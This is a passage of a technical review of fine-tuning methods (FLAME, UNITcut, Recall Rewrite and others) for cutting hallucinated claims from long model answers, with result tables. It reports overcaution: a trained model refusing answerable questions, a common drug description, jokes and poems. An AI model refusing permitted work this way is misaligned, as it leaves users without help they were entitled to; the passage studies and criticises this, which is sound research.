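The method didn't work for Becker and colleagues on the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The share of supported claims in its biographies was 34.0%, compared with 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. A likely reason is that a small model's own answers contain more inventions. Training on a model's own samples also changes it little to begin with. If the samples come from the distribution being trained, the average push on the weights is

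$$\sum_a p(a \mid q)\,\nabla \log p(a \mid q) = \nabla \sum_a p(a \mid q) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. FLAME samples with examples in the prompt and trains without them, so the model still learns to answer directly. But nothing pushes it to stop inventing. If damage to old facts were the main cause of false biographies, removing most of the new facts should have helped Qwen. The lack of any gain fits the habit account better.

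### Cutting claims by their probability

In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) removed individual claims from human-written answers. One answer in LIMA, for instance, cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for a statement about brain cells, a reference few models will have learned.

Their method, UNITcut, looks at the tokens the base model considers likely at each point in a claim. A second model sorts these into tokens that preserve the meaning, tokens that contradict it and tokens that would start a different kind of statement. With $P_s$ as the total probability of the first group and $P_c$ as that of the second, the uncertainty of the claim is

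$$u = 1 - \prod_{\text{tokens}} \frac{P_s}{P_s + P_c}.$$

Suppose the claim is that a bridge opened in 1932. At the point where the year appears, the model gives "1932" a probability of 60%, other years 20% and words such as "spring" 20%. The probability of "1932" divided by the total for all years is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If the rest of the claim adds no uncertainty, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.75, or 25%.

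UNITcut removes the most uncertain quarter of all the claims, and a language model joins the rest together. Because the cut-off is relative, it would remove a quarter of the claims even if the model being fine-tuned knew all of them, though developers can choose another fraction.

Wu and colleagues tested this on LIMA and on LFRQA, a set of long human answers in seven fields including finance and medicine. Accuracy rose in every comparison. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on ordinary answers, its biographies were 56.5% correct after a tenth of LFRQA and 50.2% correct after all of it. With UNITcut, the extra data instead raised accuracy from 59.7% to 70.5%. The accuracy gains were smaller for Qwen2.5 14B, which probably already knew more of the facts.

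A judge model, told to ignore whether the answers were true, rated Llama's answers less informative after the cuts. Qwen's answers became more informative in some cases and less in others. A variant called UNITref keeps the whole answer and adds a list of the claims the model is unsure about. Like R-Tuning, it still trains the model on the unknown facts.

### Asking the model about each claim

Token probabilities depend on wording and position, so Becker and colleagues test a model's knowledge by asking it questions. Their method, Recall Rewrite, has six steps. The base model does the third, and GPT-5 mini does the others.

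1. List everything a person would need to know to write the answer, including unstated knowledge such as how many lines a haiku has.
2. Write five questions about each item that requires knowledge, without giving away the answer.
3. Have the base model answer each question twice.
4. Judge whether each of the ten answers supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
5. Class the claim as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one.
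6. Remove the unknown claims with as few edits as possible, or replace the answer with a refusal if too little is left.

For the claim that dark matter makes up 85% of the matter in the universe, all five questions got the answer 27% both times. Every answer contradicted the claim, so the rewritten answer leaves out the figure and keeps the description of dark matter.

The claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596 was much closer.

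| Questions about Warsaw | Qwen's two answers | Got a supporting answer | Got a contradicting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the five | Both right | Yes | No |
| The other three | One right, one with the wrong city (Lwów, Kraków or Lublin) | Yes | Yes |

All five questions got a supporting answer, but three also got a contradicting one, which is one more than allowed. If Qwen had named the right city one more time, the date would have stayed in the training data.

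Becker and colleagues compared this method with FLAME, UNITcut and their own method, Evidence Rewrite. Evidence Rewrite has the base model write a long answer, checks its claims against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported ones. The table gives results for biographies of 500 people. The figures for unsupported claims are calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
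|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |
| Alibaba's own finished Qwen3-4B | 243 | 6,100 | about 4,000 | 60.5% |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the false claims but also half of the true ones. UNITcut removed nearly a third of the false claims and kept almost all of the true ones. Alibaba's own model did better than both on true claims, so training can produce frequent refusals without losing so much information. However, Alibaba used far more data and additional stages of training.

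About 12 points of Recall Rewrite's 20-point gain in accuracy come from declining the harder cases, and about eight from writing more accurately about the rest. The ordinary model was 36.0% accurate overall, but 48.5% accurate on the 248 people Recall Rewrite didn't refuse to write about. Recall Rewrite reached about 56% on the same people.

Most of the refusals were justified. For 224 of the 252 people, fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims were true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won *The Voice*.

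On WildHalu, a test that asks about 500 varied subjects, the share of supported claims rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, with 55 refusals. For example, the ordinary model described Monocle3 as a brain implant for Parkinson's disease, while the Recall Rewrite model correctly described it as software for analysing RNA data from single cells. But the Recall Rewrite model made more errors than the ordinary model about the Pokémon Glaceon, including saying that it has wings.

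### The part played by refusal examples

Becker and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on answers the base model doesn't know causes hallucination. But Recall Rewrite also turned 302 training answers into refusals, so the model might simply have learned to refuse from those examples.

Their test with different shares of known claims addresses this by using 302 refusals every time. On biographies, refusals became common only when all the claims were known. On WildHalu, they increased more gradually, from 22 with 0% known claims to 45 with 50% and 97 with 100%. The corresponding shares of supported claims were 79.0%, 78.7% and 84.7%, so all of the improvement again came between 50% and 100%.

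Another set of runs used only 100 refusals. The table combines both tests for biographies.

| Factual claims in training | Refusal examples | Refusals out of 500 | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown only | 302 | 4 | 39.1% |
| Half known, half unknown | 302 | 13 | 39.5% |
| Known only | 100 | 66 | 43.9% |
| Known only (full Recall Rewrite) | 302 | 252 | 56.2% |

Refusal examples had almost no effect when the other answers contained many claims the model didn't know. But when only known claims remained, removing two-thirds of the refusal examples reduced the model's refusals by nearly three-quarters and eliminated most of the gain in accuracy. With 100 refusal examples, Recall Rewrite was slightly less accurate on biographies than UNITcut. So frequent refusal seems to require both examples of refusing and few examples of answering without knowledge.

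Cutting claims also has an effect separate from refusals. The model trained with UNITcut gained nine points but refused only three times. Its biographies were shorter, but shortening alone would normally have removed true claims too.

In the original OpenAssistant answers, 79% of the claims that need knowledge are known, but no run tested that share with 302 refusals. Refusals change sharply somewhere between 50% and 100% known claims. If the change happens below 79%, a developer could get most of the refusals by adding refusal examples to ordinary data, without checking any claims. Training Qwen on the original answers with the same 302 refusals would settle this with little compute.

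### Refusing too much

UnknownBench is a set of three tests that mix answerable questions with questions nobody can answer. Becker and colleagues report what share of the unanswerable questions each model declined and what share of its refusals were correct. Because each test has equal numbers of both kinds of question, readers can use those two figures to calculate the share of answerable questions each model declined.

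| Test | Unanswerable questions declined, ordinary → Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions declined, ordinary → Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Questions with a noun replaced by an invented one | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

The model became better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones on the last two tests and slightly worse on the first. Mostly, though, it refused more often. Some of its refusals of answerable questions may be right, because a small model won't know all the answers, but the tests don't measure which ones it knows.

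Other refusals were clearly mistakes. The Recall Rewrite model declined to describe Lovenox, a common drug for blood clots, although all 21 claims in the ordinary model's answer were true. It also declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of them requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing, including a joke about a man who works at the US tax agency.

The model probably learned this from its training data, where GPT-5 mini had replaced answers to requests for a joke and a drawing of a cat with refusals. It had done the same to the answer to a logic puzzle about pizza, even though it had removed no claims from it. Of the 302 refusals, 114 replaced answers in which no more than a quarter of the knowledge claims were unknown, and more than half of those answers contained code. Becker and colleagues suggest never allowing a refusal when no claim has been removed,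 which would fix only seven of these refusals. A stricter rule, such as allowing refusals only when the main point of a factual answer is unknown, would probably help more.

### Unreliable labels and partly known facts

Recall Rewrite treats partly known facts inconsistently. Suppose each of the ten answers is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If every wrong answer contradicts the claim, a question avoids contradiction only when both its answers are right, which has probability $p^2$. If wrong answers are instead unrelated to the claim, a question supports it when at least one answer is right, which has probability $1-(1-p)^2$, and two such questions are enough for the claim to count as known. The table shows how often this would happen.

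| Chance that each answer is right | Wrong answers contradict the claim | Wrong answers are unrelated to it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 82% |
| 50% | 10% | 98% |
| 70% | 48% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 95% | nearly 100% |

Real answers aren't independent, but the difference is too large to ignore. A fact the model gets right half the time is nearly always kept if the model's errors are vague and nearly always removed if they are specific. Facts like these gave the best results in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments with short answers, so the removed facts may include some of the most useful training data.

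Becker and colleagues also varied the rule, using 100 refusal examples each time. When they stopped counting contradictions, the biographies contained about 900 more true claims and 1,300 more false ones. Requiring more support than the default led to slightly more true claims and fewer false ones on biographies, but fewer true claims on WildHalu. The number of refusals ranged from 34 to 66 without a clear pattern, so small differences between these runs may be due to chance.

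The finished data also fit only one base model, so a developer who switches to another has to ask the new model all the questions again. Processing the 3,468 answers cost only $44, mostly for writing the questions, but a million answers at the same rate would cost nearly $13,000 for each base model.

### Rewarding abstention instead

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of outdated labels because it scores the answers the model gives as it learns. The OLMo results allow a rough comparison. The Allen Institute for AI published its 7B OLMo model after each stage of training, and Becker and colleagues tested those versions on the same biographies as their own models.

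| OLMo 3 7B | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
| Official, after preference training | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% |
| Official, after reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |
| OpenAssistant, ordinary answers | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% |
| OpenAssistant, Recall Rewrite | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% |

The later official stages produced more refusals than Recall Rewrite and kept more true claims. Most of the refusals appeared during preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. On WildHalu, however, 82.7% of Recall Rewrite's claims were supported, compared with 78.5% of the final official model's. The official models learned from different and more varied data, so we can't tell from these figures how much rewarding abstention alone would achieve.

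Training a model to prefer more accurate answers can also make it less accurate. When Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to prefer the search-assisted biographies over its own, its accuracy fell to 23.5%, a much larger drop than when it was trained to copy them. The preferred biographies were more accurate, but they contained facts the model hadn't learned. When it was instead trained on pairs of its own biographies, ranked by accuracy, it reached 41.6%.

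Preference training for helpfulness raised the number of wrong facts per biography from 26.8 to 35.0 in the 70B model. The full FLAME recipe, which also uses pairs ranked by accuracy, gave 28.5 wrong facts and slightly more correct ones than training for helpfulness alone. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), reinforcement learning also reduced the number of claims in biographies while keeping nearly all the correct ones.

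As Goldberg predicted, rewards can't teach a response the model never produces. The ordinary Qwen model refused to write 0.8% of the biographies. If it had the same chance of refusing each time and training sampled 16 answers per person, there would be a refusal to reward for only about 12% of people. The Recall Rewrite model refused half of the biographies, so it would be a much better starting point. Editing the data first and then rewarding accurate answers and abstentions therefore looks promising, but Becker and colleagues didn't test whether the gains from the two methods add together.

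### A decision for a small dataset

Suppose a developer has 1,000 human-written answers for fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base. Half answer factual questions, and the model doesn't know the main point of 50 of these. The other half are summaries, creative writing and code.

| Answers | Treatment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 summaries of supplied texts | Keep | Experiment: FLAME worked better when it replaced only the factual answers |
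| 200 jokes, stories and poems | Keep, and allow no refusals | Inference from the jokes and poems that the Recall Rewrite model declined |
| 200 answers with code | Keep, and allow no refusals | Inference from the mistaken refusals in the training data |
| 450 factual answers whose main point the model knows | Cut the unknown claims | Experiment, with two methods and several models |
| Partly known claims in those answers | Keep | Inference from experiments on short answers |
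| 50 factual answers whose main point it doesn't know | Replace with "I don't know" | Experiment for the effect, inference for the number |

If the developer also wants the model to learn some of the new facts, those facts should go into a separate training run with self-distillation, which protected old facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. Combining such a run with these edits is untested.

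How many refusals to include depends on the cost of an error. Let a true claim be worth 1, a refusal 0 and a false claim $-L$. Recall Rewrite, with its many refusals, then beats UNITcut on biographies if

$$2{,}561 - 2{,}000L > 5{,}043 - 6{,}100L,$$

which holds when $L$ is above about 0.6. On WildHalu the same calculation gives about 2.7. For users who ask about obscure people, frequent refusals pay off even if a false claim does less harm than a true one does good. For general questions, they pay off only if a false claim is nearly three times as bad as a true one is good. These thresholds come from experiments on one small model, and applying them to another model or to other users is an inference.

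The developer can check the result with two sets of questions that are not in the training data. One should contain questions the base model reliably answers, to catch forgetting and needless refusals, and the other should contain questions it never gets right, to catch fabrication. The test should also include a few requests for jokes and code. If the model declines those, the developer should look for similar requests among the refusal examples before removing any more claims.
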